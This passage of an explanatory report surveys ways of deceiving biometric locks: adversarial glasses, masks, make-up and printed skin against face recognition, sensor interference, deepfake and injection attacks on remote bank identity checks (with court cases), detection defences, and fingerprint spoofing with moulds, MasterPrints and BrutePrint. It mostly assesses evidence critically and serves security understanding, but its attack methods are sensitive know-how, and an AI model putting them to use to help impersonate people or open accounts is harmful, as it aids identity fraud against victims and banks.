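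Sharif and colleagues also attacked Face++, a commercial cloud service, but only with altered image files. They trained it on ten people, and all four impersonations they attempted succeeded, taking an average of between 25 and 134 queries. For dodging, randomly coloured glasses worked immediately on several images. Their work showed that people could wear an adversarial perturbation, but they did not test whether paper glasses would open a commercial lock.

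### Stickers, masks, make-up and printed skin

Later researchers tried to overcome the limitations of the glasses. Komkov and Petiushko attacked ArcFace with a printed paper sticker on a hat. Another group used an ordinary sticker, which needed no special printing, and optimised only its position and rotation on the face.

Zolfi and colleagues looked for a single mask pattern that would hide any wearer from face recognition. They optimised it on 500 photographs of 100 people, using a three-dimensional model of each face to simulate how the mask would sit on it, and printed it on fabric. In a test that imitated closed-circuit television, the system counted a wearer as identified if it recognised them in enough frames within a short window. It identified 3.34% of people in the patterned mask and at least 83.34% in every other mask tested. According to the survey *Physical Adversarial Attacks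 For Camera-based Smart Systems* (2023), 30 people took part, so the system identified one person in the patterned mask and at least 25 in each of the others.

With make-up, there is no object to remove, but fitting it to a face takes work. *Adversarial Camouflage* (Borsukiewicz, Lunghi and colleagues, 2026) describes ImU, a method that calculates make-up, such as lipstick, for impersonating someone else. It needs photographs of both people and a new calculation for each pair. The paper also describes ProjAttacker, which projects a calculated pattern of light onto the face. This requires no printing, but the attacker must bring a projector and control the lighting.

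Researchers tested few of these designs on products in use. Yang and colleagues compared seven earlier attacks using glasses, hats, stickers and masks, leaving out make-up and projected light. They found that researchers had tried one glasses design and one sticker design on commercial recognisers, and a different attack on commercial liveness checks. None of the seven had been tested on both, although a real lock usually combines a recogniser with a liveness check.

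Yang and colleagues set out to fill this gap with a patch of artificial skin that has both shape and colour. A flat print looks wrong to a depth or infrared camera, while a 3D-printed surface glued to the face can look much like a face to both. Directly optimising thousands of points on that surface tends to produce something that deceives only the model used in the calculation. The group instead used a statistical model of human faces:

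shape = average shape + B₁α + B₂β
texture = average texture + B₃τ

The columns of B₁, B₂ and B₃ describe common ways faces differ in identity, expression and colouring. The attacker adjusts only the weights α, β and τ, 224 numbers in all, so the result stays close to a plausible face and transfers better to unknown models. The group tested the patches on recognition services from Amazon, Face++ and Tencent, four commercial liveness services, two popular phones and two access-control systems. It reports deceiving products of every type, including phones that unlocked for the wrong person.

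This is better evidence of a practical threat than the glasses, because the object had to get through every stage of the system. It also makes an adversarial perturbation harder to distinguish from an ordinary mask, since the calculation starts from the victim's own face shape and colouring.

### Interfering with the light or the camera

Two experiments by the same pair of researchers in 2026 left the face alone. Fitzsimmons and Czajka (2026), in *Ghost Attack*, revived Pepper's Ghost, a nineteenth-century stage trick in which an angled sheet of glass reflects an image into the audience's view. Here the audience is a camera, and the reflection comes from a tablet showing the target's face:

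captured image = (1 − R)·attacker's face + R·target's face

R is the share of light the glass reflects, about 9% in the experiment, so the tablet has to be bright compared with the attacker's face. According to the paper, the method defeats face matching, liveness detection and morph detection at once.

The detailed results are much weaker than that. The attack was tested on photographs of 100 people, not living people, shown on a laptop screen and filmed through the glass by a phone. ArcFace accepted 32.75% of frames as somebody else, which is the headline figure, but 25.34% of frames matched a third person, which is no use to someone trying to open the target's account. Across five open models, between 0.47% and 9.30% of frames matched the target. These figures come from a threshold loose enough to accept 5% of comparisons between different people without any attack, so even the best result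 is only about twice what chance would give. At a 1% false match rate, two models never matched the target, and the highest rate among the other three was 7.26%. An attacker with unlimited tries would do better, since 27 of the 100 videos contained at least one matching frame for the model with the 7.26% rate, but many real locks use far stricter thresholds.

The liveness experiment shows little about the effect of the glass. Three detectors passed roughly 80% to 96% of the attack frames as live, but they also passed about 90% to 95% of the frames without any reflection. Those frames showed photographs on a screen, which a liveness check should reject. The morph detectors, which the researchers trained themselves, missed between 16% and 61% of the attack frames at a calibrated threshold. The paper gives each rate separately, but not the share of frames that passed all three stages.

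The other experiment used a form of sensor spoofing. In *Intentional Electromagnetic Interference Attacks on Facial Recognition*, Fitzsimmons and Czajka (2026) placed a coil close to an unmodified phone and used radio-frequency interference to add shifting vertical lines to its front camera's picture. They again filmed faces on a screen, this time 50 of them, and tested seven matchers. With DINOv3, a general vision model not trained specifically for faces, the rate of failing to match a person with themselves rose from under 1% to 100% at a false match rate of 0.1%. The commercial matcher VeriLook went from no failures to 22%, or 11 of the 50 faces. Three smaller face models got slightly worse, and two large ones that use ArcFace's training method made no errors with or without the interference.

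The rates for a real device could differ because the researchers compared frames from the same clip with each other, whereas a lock compares a new image with a clean one from enrolment. Their results suggest that the method would not help a thief unlock a stolen phone, although they propose that use. The interference can make the owner unrecognisable, but it cannot make the system match a face to one chosen person. It suits someone who wants to stop a camera from working and can get within a few centimetres of it.

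### Impersonation at a gate, a door or a phone

Entering a country under another name is a large reward for fooling a border gate, but the attacker gets few tries and faces a serious penalty if caught. The attacker also needs a matching identity document, and an officer may be watching. Patterned glasses would have to fool the software without making any officer doubt that the face matches the passport.

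Border authorities have identified a cruder possible attack, in which someone wears a T-shirt printed with the document holder's face. Ibsen, Ide and colleagues (2026), in *Detection of T-shirt Presentation Attacks in Face Recognition Systems*, analysed 1,608 images of eight people wearing 100 such shirts in a bright room. Three face detectors found the printed face in more than 99% of images. They usually found the real face too, even when a medical mask covered part of it, and a gate that detects both may use the real one. When wearers hid their faces with their hands, the detectors found the real face in fewer than 8% of images. A 2023 study found that two recognition systems accepted about 99% of these attacks if the real face was hidden and the attacker knew the reference photograph. The printed image needs no optimisation because it is almost the same as the picture on file.

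Covering one's face at a border gate is conspicuous, so the high rate applies mainly where nobody is watching. Ibsen and colleagues also found a simple countermeasure, a program that measures how far the lowest detected face is below the top of the detected person. It distinguished every shirt attack from the genuine attempts. The best of the earlier detectors, several of which examined only the cropped face, had an error rate of about 12.5%. The program assumes that only one person is in view, and the researchers tested it only in front of a plain wall.

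Attackers have more freedom with a phone or an unattended door because nobody is there to notice a strange object on the face. Simple fakes are again the obvious first choice. According to Ibsen and colleagues, several studies found that recognisers without a liveness check accepted more than 90% of printed photographs and screen replays. Shaped masks did not always do better. Custom silicone masks of eight people fooled commercial systems in up to 28.2% of attempts at a false match rate of 0.1%, but the systems rejected them at 0.01%.

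An impersonator at a door therefore mostly has to beat the liveness check, and cheap masks sometimes can. In *Introducing Nylon Face Mask Attacks*, Manasa, Patwardhan and colleagues (2025) bought 28 stretchy masks printed with people's faces and used a phone to film them on 25 volunteers and on mannequins. They then ran five liveness detectors that had not been trained on such masks. When volunteers wore the masks over their faces, the equal error rate, at which a detector accepts the same share of attacks as it rejects of honest users, ranged from about 2% for the best detector to 17% for the worst. With the masks on the back of the head, it ranged from 4% to 28%. The study did not test whether a recogniser would match the masks to the people printed on them, which a successful break-in would also require.

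A plain copy of the target's face is hard to improve on for impersonation when the system has no liveness check. Optimisation becomes useful when a flat copy fails the liveness check, as with Yang and colleagues' printed skin, or when the attacker must leave most of their own face visible. The extra work makes sense for opening a door that protects something valuable or unlocking a particular person's phone, but a thief with many stolen phones would have to make a new object for each owner.

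### Dodging police, shop and workplace cameras

People often have reasons other than crime for avoiding recognition. *AuraMask* (2026) notes that employers use face recognition to manage workers closely and undermine unions, and that police forces have misused it to identify and arrest political opponents. A protester and a shoplifter on a store's watchlist have the same technical aim, which is for an ordinary camera to record their face without linking it to a name.

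Several experiments with calculated patterns included plain controls, which makes it possible to check the common objection that a plain disguise or a bad picture would work just as well.

Kaznacheev, Mikhalchuk and colleagues (2025), in *Real-World Transferable Adversarial Attack on Face-Recognition Systems*, built a grey forehead patch using only ArcFace's similarity scores from about 10,000 queries. In image files, they compared it with a blank grey rectangle and a picture of a stranger's forehead. Leonenkova, Shumitskaya and colleagues (2026), in *From Pixels to Reality*, had five volunteers hold a phone near their mouths in front of a commercial face-recognition camera whose internals the researchers did not know. The phone displayed a pattern calculated on three open models. Patterns from earlier attacks, shown the same way, worked in 24% to 28% of trials.

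In the largest of these tests, Borsukiewicz and colleagues painted stripes and chevrons on 20 people. Their program adjusted only the width, angle and colours of the pattern, so that an amateur could copy it in five to ten minutes. They took 1,120 photographs in good light, from five angles and two distances, and ran ten open recognisers on them.

| Attack | System | Plain version: wearer not recognised | Optimised version: wearer not recognised |
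|---|---|---|---|
| Fabric mask (Zolfi and colleagues) | open model | at most 17% | 97% |
| Forehead patch, image files (Kaznacheev and colleagues) | ArcFace | 2% blank, 6% stranger's forehead | 81% |
| Forehead patch, image files (Kaznacheev and colleagues) | FaceNet | 16% blank, 68% stranger's forehead | 86% |
| Phone near the mouth (Leonenkova and colleagues) | commercial camera | no effect reported from blank or random screens | 48–56% |
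| Face paint (Borsukiewicz and colleagues) | average of ten open models | 5% | 20% |

Optimisation makes an attack more effective when the object is small and most of the face stays visible, but how much it helps depends on the model. Against FaceNet, an older network, a picture of someone else's forehead had most of the effect of the optimised patch, while against ArcFace it had almost none. The radio interference experiment fits this pattern, because the slightly damaged pictures had no effect on the two strongest face models.

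The table also shows that face paint can work much less well on real faces than in digital images. When Borsukiewicz and colleagues used an image generator to add their best pattern to photographs, the average accuracy of the ten models fell to 26%, but on real painted faces it was 80%. The two FaceNet models dropped to around 50%, while several newer ones stayed above 90%. Some volunteers said their phones would not unlock while they wore the paint, and the researchers suggest that phones use especially strict thresholds. That would make phones the easiest systems to dodge, though doing so is least useful there because it only locks out the owner. The researchers also expect the paint to work better against searches of very large databases, where a weakened match is more easily lost among many similar faces, but they did not test this.

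A person in the street also has to stay unrecognised from one frame to the next. Kaznacheev and colleagues filmed ten people walking towards a camera while wearing the printed patch. ArcFace failed to recognise the wearer in 63% to 72% of frames, so it still succeeded in more than a quarter. The fabric mask did much better under a rule that required repeated recognition, but its designers had optimised it on open models similar to those they tested. A protester does not know which model the police use. Painted chevrons have the further problem that strangers can see them from across the road.

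None of these experiments compared a calculated pattern with the obvious alternative, a scarf and dark glasses. The T-shirt study came closest, since it found that hands over the face prevented detection in more than 90% of images, so the recogniser had no face to match. Borsukiewicz and colleagues concede that covering the face is usually simpler and gives stronger anonymity, and present their paint as a way to make mass surveillance more expensive. A calculated pattern has an advantage only when a person must keep their face mostly uncovered.

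## How do fraudsters pass remote face checks at banks and public services?

Many banks and public services let people prove their identity from home with a phone or laptop. A fraudster who applies this way controls the camera and has no border officer or passers-by watching. In June 2026 a Dutch court sentenced a man who had opened dozens of bank accounts in other people's names by passing such checks.

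### The steps of a remote check

The applicant photographs an identity document. Software reads the details and looks for signs of forgery. The applicant then takes a selfie or a short video, and a face recogniser compares it with the portrait on the document. A liveness check may ask the applicant to move, for example by turning their head. Staff may review doubtful cases or carry out the whole check by video call.

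Unlike a phone's owner, a new bank customer has no record on file and usually supplies both the selfie and the identity document whose portrait it is compared with. A fraudster can therefore forge a document with their own portrait. The face match is then correct, and only the document check can catch the fraud. They can also use a genuine stolen document and make the selfie resemble its holder. If the bank takes the portrait from a passport's chip or a government database, the fraudster can alter only the selfie.

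In a presentation attack, a fraudster might show the camera a photograph of the document holder on a screen. Because the photograph shows the right face, the main obstacle is the liveness check, which looks for signs such as the edge of a sheet of paper, reflections from a screen or a lack of depth.

An injection attack leaves none of those traces, because the camera never films a fake. If the fraudster injects an old video of a real person, the signs of life in it are genuine, and software that looks for AI-generated faces will find nothing. A human reviewer sees the same convincing video, which is false only in being passed off as a live recording from this phone.

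A live face swap can follow new instructions during a face check, unlike an old video. A program replaces the fraudster's face with the victim's in each frame, so the victim's face appears to move as the fraudster moves. The World Economic Forum's *Unmasking Cybercrime* (2026) describes face swapping as an AI-enabled form of impersonation and identity theft. According to *Not All Challenges Are Equal* (2026), a live swap now takes one public photograph, an ordinary graphics card and a few minutes of preparation.

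### Why control of the device matters

When a bank checks a customer's face remotely, it owns only the computer that receives the result, whereas a border authority also owns the camera at its gate. The applicant's device supplies the picture and most of the evidence about where it came from, including the type of device and the name of its camera. Persona (2025), a company that sells identity checks, describes fraudsters who make a laptop look like a phone taking a selfie.

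The bank can look for contradictions in what the device reports. But someone with full control of the device can in principle falsify every report, so these checks make an attack harder without ruling it out. The fraudster can also rehearse in private and discard bad recordings. Limiting failed attempts per identity helps less than it does on a phone lock, because the fraudster can start again with another stolen document.

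### The ABN AMRO accounts

The Dutch bank ABN AMRO asked new customers for a photo of an identity document and a selfie. Dutch News' *Man opened 46 bank accounts using deepfakes and stolen IDs* describes how a man got past this check with doctored images of his own face. Patishman, an executive at the identity-checking company Regula, says the selfies were altered to resemble each passport holder, "manipulated just enough to pass weak controls". The resemblance only had to be close enough to exceed the face match's threshold.

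Some of the documents came from social media. Others came from people who answered an advert for a flat in Amsterdam on Marktplaats, a Dutch sales website, and were told to send a copy of their identity document for verification. One advert may bring in many stolen documents, so each can cost very little.

The scheme came to light when an application combined a woman's document with a selfie showing a man's face. ABN AMRO investigated and found what prosecutors called "extensive fraud". The man told the court he knew nothing about the deepfakes. He said he had photographed himself for a job making AI-generated TikTok videos, and that somebody else had taken over his computer remotely and produced the images. But investigators had found several of the photographs and documents on his phone. He said the original photographs might have got there through links on Telegram. He had also transferred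 money to some of the accounts.

Prosecutors asked for 30 months in prison, six of them suspended, and €6,240 in compensation for the bank. On 17 June 2026 the Amsterdam district court imposed that prison sentence. It set the compensation at just over €13,000, according to Drimble's *Celstraf voor oplichten van ABN Amro met behulp van deepfakes* (2026). The case concerned 46 accounts, but Drimble's *2,5 jaar cel voor man die foto´s vervalste om bankrekeningen te openen* (2026), which carries the opening of a report by the Dutch broadcaster NOS, reports 47. It also gives the man's age as 34 and dates the accounts to 2025.

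An account opened in a stranger's name starts out empty, but criminals can use it to commit other fraud. Drimble's *Man opende 47 bankrekeningen bij ABN Amro met deepfake-foto`s van slachtoffers* (2026) reports that fraudsters used such accounts for bank-helpdesk fraud, among other things. In that kind of fraud, a caller pretends to work for the victim's bank and persuades the victim to move money. An account in somebody else's name lets the caller receive the money without it leading straight back to them.

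The penalty is much better documented than the profit. The unsuspended 24 months amount to just over two weeks in prison for each of the 47 accounts. The compensation he owes the bank comes to roughly €280 per account, but that isn't a measure of what he earned. Dutch News gives no figure for his income, his spending or the number of applications that ABN AMRO rejected, so it is impossible to calculate his profit or success rate, or to tell whether the fraud was worth the penalty even by his own standards.

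Opening so many accounts also raised his risk of being caught. If a fraudster makes a visible mistake in 2% of applications (an invented figure), the chance of at least one mistake in 47 applications is about 61%. One mistake can expose all the accounts if the same person, device or payments connect them. The selfies all started as pictures of the same man, so a search for similar faces among new customers might have linked them, depending on how much he had altered them.

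### An arrest in Spain, and two older cases

Spain's National Police arrested a man in Murcia whom they accuse of attacking a more valuable target, a company that issues digital certificates. Europa Press' *Detenido al fallar la máscara facial de IA* (2026) reported the arrest on 11 August 2026. According to SC Media's *Cybercriminal caught after face-changing software glitch exposes identity* (2026), he allegedly made 38 attempts to impersonate 30 people at the company. A digital certificate identifies its holder online and can produce legally recognised electronic signatures in Spain and other EU countries. Someone who obtains one in another person's name may therefore be able to deal with many organisations without passing a face check at each.

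The company verified applicants by live video. The police allege that the man used face-changing software and forged documents, with special lighting to imitate the documents' security features. The software failed for a moment and the verification camera recorded his real face. Investigators also linked him to 24 devices with more than 320 phone lines, many of them registered under stolen identities.

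If the allegation is accurate, this operation was much more elaborate than altering selfies and had a large fixed cost to recover. At least 22 of the 30 names were used in only one attempt, so he relied more on new identities than on retrying the same one. SC Media does not report how many certificates he obtained, and he has not been convicted on the evidence reported in August.

Both men were noticed because they made errors that anyone could have seen. Fraudsters who make no visible errors are less likely to appear in the news, so these two cases don't show that such frauds are usually clumsy.

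Criminals were attacking remote checks well before current face-swapping software existed. In 2021 Chinese media reported a prosecution in Shanghai over false tax invoices with a total face value of about 500 million yuan, then around $76 million. Prosecutors said the group had bought photographs of people's faces, animated them and fed the videos to a government identity check through a phone with a manipulated camera, a method known as an injection attack. The group's reward was much smaller than the invoice total, because sellers of false invoices receive only a fraction of the face value.

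In 2024 the security company Group-IB described phone malware that posed as a legitimate app, asked victims to record their faces and photograph their identity documents, and sent the files to criminals. Group-IB suspected that the criminals used the recordings to make deepfakes and get into bank accounts. The malware did not have to break the phone's face lock, because the victims made the recordings themselves.

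### Official warnings

The cybercrime unit of India's Ministry of Home Affairs warned of similar methods in June 2026, according to *AI Deepfakes Threaten Financial Systems* (2026), a report by the news agency IANS. Fraudsters approach people through social media, dating apps, job sites or phone calls, then obtain footage of their faces in deceptive video calls or fake job interviews. They may persuade a victim to do things that liveness checks often ask for, such as looking straight at the screen, turning their head, blinking repeatedly or speaking.

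The ministry advised people to lock their biometric profiles, watch for alerts about attempted logins and treat a sudden loss of mobile service as a possible sign that someone has taken over their number. It told financial companies to add deepfake detection when they enrol customers. The advisory gives no figures for cases or losses. It describes "observed threat trends" and states that these do not imply a weakness in any particular organisation, so it shows official concern but does not establish that anyone has successfully attacked an Indian bank.

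The Alan Turing Institute's *Generative AI and the rise of credential fraud in digital public infrastructure* (2025) warns of a growing threat to the identity platforms that governments use to deliver services. It found that identity-related entries in the National Vulnerability Database, a US catalogue of security flaws, rose 300% between 2020 and 2025. That figure covers many kinds of software flaw, including some unrelated to faces, so it doesn't measure how often attackers fool face checks. It does suggest that they may have other ways into these platforms.

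### How common is each kind of selfie fraud?

"Deepfake" is a poor name for this whole class of fraud because it describes what a picture contains but not how the picture reached the bank, and many successful fakes involve no AI. In September 2026, Persona and researchers at the University at Buffalo published *A Digital Taxonomy of Fraud*, a classification of selfie fraud. Singal (2026) reports in *Beyond 'deepfake'* that the taxonomy is meant to give the industry a common language. Persona says the accompanying dataset is aligned with the attacks it sees every day.

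Persona also took on Zhaofeng Si, a doctoral student at Buffalo who studies the detection of AI-generated images, to help build a benchmark for selfie fraud. In an article republished by SecuritySenses, the company justifies this work by saying that academic datasets often lack contact with real fraud. The complaint is reasonable, since a detector trained only on laboratory fakes may miss the kinds that criminals prefer. But Persona, which sells detection, also helps decide which kinds of fraud the benchmark covers.

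In a separate count, Persona (2026) sorted more than 27 million failed selfie checks from early 2026 by how the selfie was delivered and what it showed. It included only failures that its software attributed to fraud, rather than to problems such as poor lighting.

| How the selfie reached the service | No AI content | AI content | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Presentation attack | 17.9 million (66.2%) | 5.4 million (20%) | 86.2% |
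| Injection attack | 2.8 million (10.3%) | 952,000 (3.5%) | 13.8% |

Most detected attempts were therefore simple, such as a picture held up to a camera. Even among the injected selfies, videos of real people outnumbered AI-generated or AI-altered faces by almost three to one. Persona suggests that attackers who inject video may choose real footage to avoid deepfake detectors. Some of the people in these videos were tricked into recording them, and others were paid without fully understanding the purpose. About 82% of the injections used a virtual camera, software that presents a video file or altered stream to other programs as if it came from a real camera. The rest came from phones whose built-in protections the attacker had disabled.

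These are failed attempts, and the successful ones could be distributed very differently. Suppose Persona's software catches 99% of presentation attacks and 90% of injection attacks (again, invented rates). Since it caught 23.3 million presentation attacks and 3.75 million injections, it would have missed about 235,000 and 417,000 respectively. Injection would then account for nearly two-thirds of the successes, though it made up only 14% of the detected attempts.

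Persona also acknowledges that it counts every failure as fraud, although its customers set different thresholds and a selfie that fails at one company might pass at another. It says it counts attempts rather than people, so a single gang with bots can add hundreds of thousands. Coco Tang, one of its product architects, calls these mass attempts "fraud slop" and says more sophisticated attacks tend to appear where the target is valuable.

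This is what the profit formula would predict. In early 2025, Persona found criminal marketplaces selling a person's details, documents and video selfies together for $12. If each package is good for one attempt and there are no other costs, a fraudster seeking accounts worth $50 each profits only if more than 24% of attempts succeed. For accounts worth $5,000, the threshold is 0.24%. A higher price may buy something more elaborate, though asking prices don't show how often a product works. *Web fraud enters a new age* (Fadilpašić, 2026) reports complete synthetic identities on sale from $200. A synthetic identity belongs to no real person, so there is no victim to notice a strange letter from a bank.

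Other companies publish figures that look comparable but measure different things:

- Entrust's *Deepfakes, Social Engineering, and Injection Attacks on the Rise* (2025) links deepfakes to one in five biometric fraud attempts and reports a 40% rise in injection attacks in a year.
- LexisNexis Risk Solutions (2026) classes one in 11 attempts to create a new account in 2025 as a fraud attack, by any method.
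- ASIS International, an association of security professionals, cites a breakdown in which live face swaps made up 17.6% of deepfake fraud in 2025.

Entrust's one in five is close to Persona's 23.5% for AI content, which gives both some support. But all these companies sell identity or fraud checks, or rely on data from companies that do, and each sees only attempts against its own customers. A rise in detected injections may also reflect better detection. None of the companies' figures measures money lost. LexisNexis Risk Solutions says fraudsters use the accounts to make unauthorised payments, launder money and claim new-customer bonuses, among other things, and the rewards from these uses are very different. The €13,000 order in Amsterdam is an official figure, but it covers only one offender's debt to one bank.

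### Can a service detect an injected video?

*X-rated Compliance Theater* (2026) independently tested products in use for a less lucrative kind of face check, age verification. It examined 15 companies that verify ages for adult websites in Europe, ten of which estimate age from a selfie. The researchers tried three ways of controlling the software's input: showing images on a second screen, running the check on a laptop that imitated a phone, and using a real phone modified to replace the camera's picture.

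The second screen was the least effective method, but it still worked against five of the ten companies, though this is not a success rate per attempt. Three companies did not appear to detect it with any of the images or videos tested. Both kinds of injection worked better, which is strong evidence that a liveness check designed for screens and photographs does not protect the channel behind the camera.

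A bank's check should be harder to pass than an age check, because age estimation accepts any face that looks old enough, while a bank also compares the face with a document. Someone attacking an age check also has less to gain and less to fear than someone opening accounts for a fraud ring. The test is therefore evidence about the liveness and injection defences that both kinds of service need, but it doesn't measure how often bank fraud succeeds.

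One possible defence is to ask for unpredictable movements. If a service chooses three movements in order from a list of eight, with repeats allowed, there are 8³ = 512 possible sequences, so a fraudster with one recorded sequence has a 1 in 512 chance of matching the request. The protection is weaker if the fraudster has separate clips of the victim making every listed movement, as the Indian advisory suggests some may, and can play them in the right order. Randomness does little against a live face swap, because the fraudster can perform whatever the service asks for. To detect the swap, the service has to ask for something the software renders badly, such as an unusual pose or an object passing in front of the face.

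*Not All Challenges Are Equal* tested this idea in 108 live sessions with six people and 24 impersonated identities. The researchers fed the output of two face-swapping programs into the check through a virtual camera, and combined existing deepfake detectors with randomly chosen gestures. Some gestures made the swaps easier to detect, but others gave little or no benefit. A service that chooses gestures only for customers' convenience may therefore gain little security from them.

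The researchers also measured how long each person took to complete a gesture. This signal had an AUC of 0.732, meaning that a randomly chosen attack would look more suspicious than a randomly chosen honest session about 73% of the time. Guessing would score 0.5 and perfect separation 1. The measured time included delays from the face-swapping software and the virtual camera as well as the person's reaction, so a faster computer might hide an attacker, and a slow phone might make an honest customer look suspicious. The test included only six people, which is enough to identify promising gestures but not to establish how often the method would fail among millions of customers.

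Another approach is to examine the device instead of the face. *Virtual camera detection* (2025) deals with recognising the software that most of Persona's injection attackers used. This method can catch someone who sends video through a virtual camera even if the video is genuine and shows a real person. It would not by itself stop an attacker who alters the picture inside a modified phone.

Services can also check a phone's motion sensors, because a person taking a selfie moves the phone slightly. If the selfie is an old video, the movement may be missing or may not match the picture. *Selfie-Capture Dynamics as an Auxiliary Signal Against Deepfakes and Injection Attacks* (2026) notes that recent European requirements, ETSI TS 119 461 and CEN/TS 18099, encourage services to look for evidence beyond the camera image. The researchers used a commercial identity-checking app to record 375 genuine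 selfie captures by 30 people, with 50 motion readings a second. To simulate attacks, they added recordings from a stationary phone and a handheld phone, as well as motion data shifted in time.

The best equal error rate, 1.07%, measures how well the method told users apart by their movements on the same device in the same session, not how well it detects injected video. A fraudster who controls the phone could also try to supply false motion data that matches the video. The researchers have not yet tested the method across different phones and sessions, or against real injection attacks.

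## How can fingerprint locks be deceived?

Fingerprint locks give an attacker less freedom than remote face checks do, because the sensor usually belongs to someone else and many phones require a passcode after five failed tries. An attacker can copy the owner's fingerprint, use a print that resembles many people's, or bypass the limit on tries and keep guessing.

### Matching part of a finger

Traditional matching software looks for minutiae, the points where a ridge ends or splits in two. *DeepMasterPrints* (Bontrager, Roy and colleagues, 2017) describes each one with three numbers (x, y, θ), its position and the direction of the ridge there. Two prints match if enough of these points line up. Other matchers use the spacing of the ridges or features that a neural network has learned. Some combine minutiae with learned features. For example, one system described in *LivDet2025* (Orrù, Micheletto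 and colleagues, 2026) cuts out a small image around each minutia and uses a neural network to turn it into a list of numbers.

A phone's sensor is often smaller than a fingertip, so it captures only some of the minutiae. Partial prints from two people are more likely to resemble each other than whole prints are. Because owners never place a finger in quite the same position twice, the phone stores several partial prints at enrolment and accepts a match with any of them. Roy, Memon and Ross investigated the risk this creates, especially for people who enrol several fingers, in *MasterPrint* (2017).

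Suppose a phone stores k partial prints and allows n tries, and each comparison with a stranger's print has the same independent chance of a false match, FMR. Then:

chance of at least one false match = 1 − (1 − FMR)^(k·n)

If a lock stores 12 prints and allows five tries, an attacker gets 60 comparisons. The chance of at least one false match is about 0.6% if the false match rate is 1 in 10,000, and about 45% if it is 1 in 100. Enrolling a second finger doubles the number of stored prints and raises these chances to about 1.2% and 70%.

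Phone makers normally measure errors per attempt rather than per comparison. *BrutePrint* (Chen and He, 2023) gives the maximum acceptable rate for phones as one false acceptance in 50,000 attempts. At that rate, a stranger who makes five attempts has about a 1 in 10,000 chance of unlocking the phone, the same as with one guess at a random four-digit PIN.

The stored prints overlap because they come from one finger, so a print that fails against the first will probably fail against the others. The formula overstates the risk because it assumes the comparisons are independent. But it understates the risk if the attacker can choose a print that matches unusually often.

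### Copying one person's finger

To copy a finger, an attacker needs an impression of the finger that a particular victim enrolled. In 2002 the Japanese researcher Tsutomu Matsumoto got past 11 commercial readers with fake fingers made of gelatine. A newsletter quoted in a report on the Information Security News mailing list put the cost of the ingredients at $10 and compared his workspace to a home kitchen. Vance Bjorn of Digital Persona, a maker of fingerprint products, replied that the process was fairly elaborate and had worked in a laboratory, and that makers had many countermeasures available.

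Fake prints soon defeated Apple's first fingerprint sensor for phones, introduced in 2013. In 2020 Rascagneres and Ventura, researchers at Cisco's security research arm, Talos, tested whether 3D printing had made fingerprints easier to copy. *Phone, computer fingerprint scanners can be defeated with 3-D printing* describes three ways of collecting a print, each suited to a different attacker. An attacker could press the victim's finger into a mould, for example while the victim was unconscious or drunk, take an image from a fingerprint reader like those at borders, or photograph a print left on a glass. The researchers' budget was $2,000, according to Biometric Update's *Fingerprint biometrics for mobile devices perform badly in tests*.

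The researchers tried their best fake 20 times on each device and report an average success rate of about 80%. According to CyberScoop, that average is for the devices they managed to unlock, which included eight models of phone, laptop and padlock. The fakes never worked on a Samsung A70 phone, two encrypted USB drives or five laptops running Windows 10, although the same fake opened a MacBook Pro in 95% of attempts. The five laptops all used the comparison software built into Windows, so the fakes' failure on them is close to a single result.

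With an 80% success rate per try, five tries are nearly always enough, but making a good fake was slow. A mould half a millimetre too large or too small was useless, and the resin shrank as it hardened. Rascagneres and Ventura made more than 50 moulds over several months. Henniger and colleagues had rated making a fake from an image as much easier than obtaining the print, but this experience suggests that they underestimated how hard the fake is to make. A practised team may be faster. Rascagneres and Ventura mention a group from the Chinese company Tencent that reportedly copied a print from a glass in 20 minutes at a hacking contest in 2019, using about €200 of hardware, but did not publish its method.

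The number of tries allowed varied widely between products. Apple allowed five before asking for the PIN. Samsung allowed 50, with a 30-second wait after every five, and an Honor phone allowed more than 70 without reaching a limit. The padlock had no apparent limit either.

The tests covered three types of sensor. Capacitive sensors measure small electrical differences between ridges and valleys, optical sensors photograph the ridges, and ultrasonic sensors use echoes. On average, the fakes worked best on ultrasonic sensors, but Rascagneres and Ventura found that no type was clearly better overall. Samsung's ultrasonic S10 had another weakness, which a user discovered by accident after putting a silicone cover on her phone. Chen and He explain that the texture of some screen protectors could interfere with matching and let an unregistered finger unlock the phone. Samsung fixed the fault with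 a software update.

### A print that matches many people

Roy, Memon and Ross proposed that a thief without a usable impression of a phone owner's finger could try a "MasterPrint", a real or artificial print that matches many people by chance. They examined 8,200 partial prints with commercial software and found an average of 92 potential MasterPrints in each random batch, according to Help Net Security's *Similarities in partial fingerprints may trick biometric security systems*. Memon compared the idea to trying the PIN 1234, which he said is right about 4% of the time.

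The group also made artificial MasterPrints with a program that changed a set of minutiae step by step and kept each change that made the set match more people. The program produced a list of points, but an attacker needs a picture to make a fake finger.

Bontrager and colleagues solved this problem with DeepMasterPrints. They trained a neural network to turn 100 random numbers into a realistic image of a partial print. A search program then looked for the numbers whose print matched the most people. It generated a group of prints, counted each one's matches, and produced new candidates similar to the best. Each search ran for three days. The search needed only the matcher's answers, so it would work as a black-box attack against any matcher that the attacker could query freely.

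The main dataset held 12 partial prints for each of 720 people. The researchers used the prints of half of the people for the search and tested the result on the other 360, counting a person as matched if any of the 12 prints matched. The table compares their results and those for the earlier MasterPrints with the formula's predictions for ordinary prints.

| False match rate per comparison | One ordinary print (formula) | Five ordinary prints (formula) | One MasterPrint | Five MasterPrints in turn | One DeepMasterPrint |
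|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 0.12% | 0.6% | 1.88% | 6.88% | 1.11% |
| 0.1% | 1.2% | 5.8% | 6.60% | 30.69% | 22.50% |
| 1% | 11.4% | 45% | 33.40% | 77.92% | 76.67% |

At a false match rate of 0.1%, one DeepMasterPrint matched 81 of the 360 people, about 19 times as many as the formula predicts. At 0.01%, it matched only four, a smaller share than the older method achieved. Bontrager and colleagues consider 0.01% an unlikely setting because it would inconvenience honest users, but Chen and He point out that phones have to meet an even stricter standard. These results are therefore better evidence about loosely set readers than about phones.

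The prints were also much less effective on software they were not optimised for. On a second commercial matcher, the best DeepMasterPrint matched 0.83%, 3.61% and 25.28% of people at the same three rates. All these comparisons used image files. Bontrager and colleagues suggest that an attacker could transfer the images to fake fingers, but they did not make any or try to unlock a phone.

### Defeating the limit on tries

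Guessing becomes practical if a phone stops counting failed attempts. Chen and He tested ten phones from seven brands for flaws that cause this. They placed a small circuit board between the fingerprint sensor and the processor so that they could replace the sensor's image with one from a collection of prints. Their attack, BrutePrint, is therefore an injection attack and needs no fake finger. The attacker needs the phone for several hours, has to open its case, and spends about $15 on equipment.

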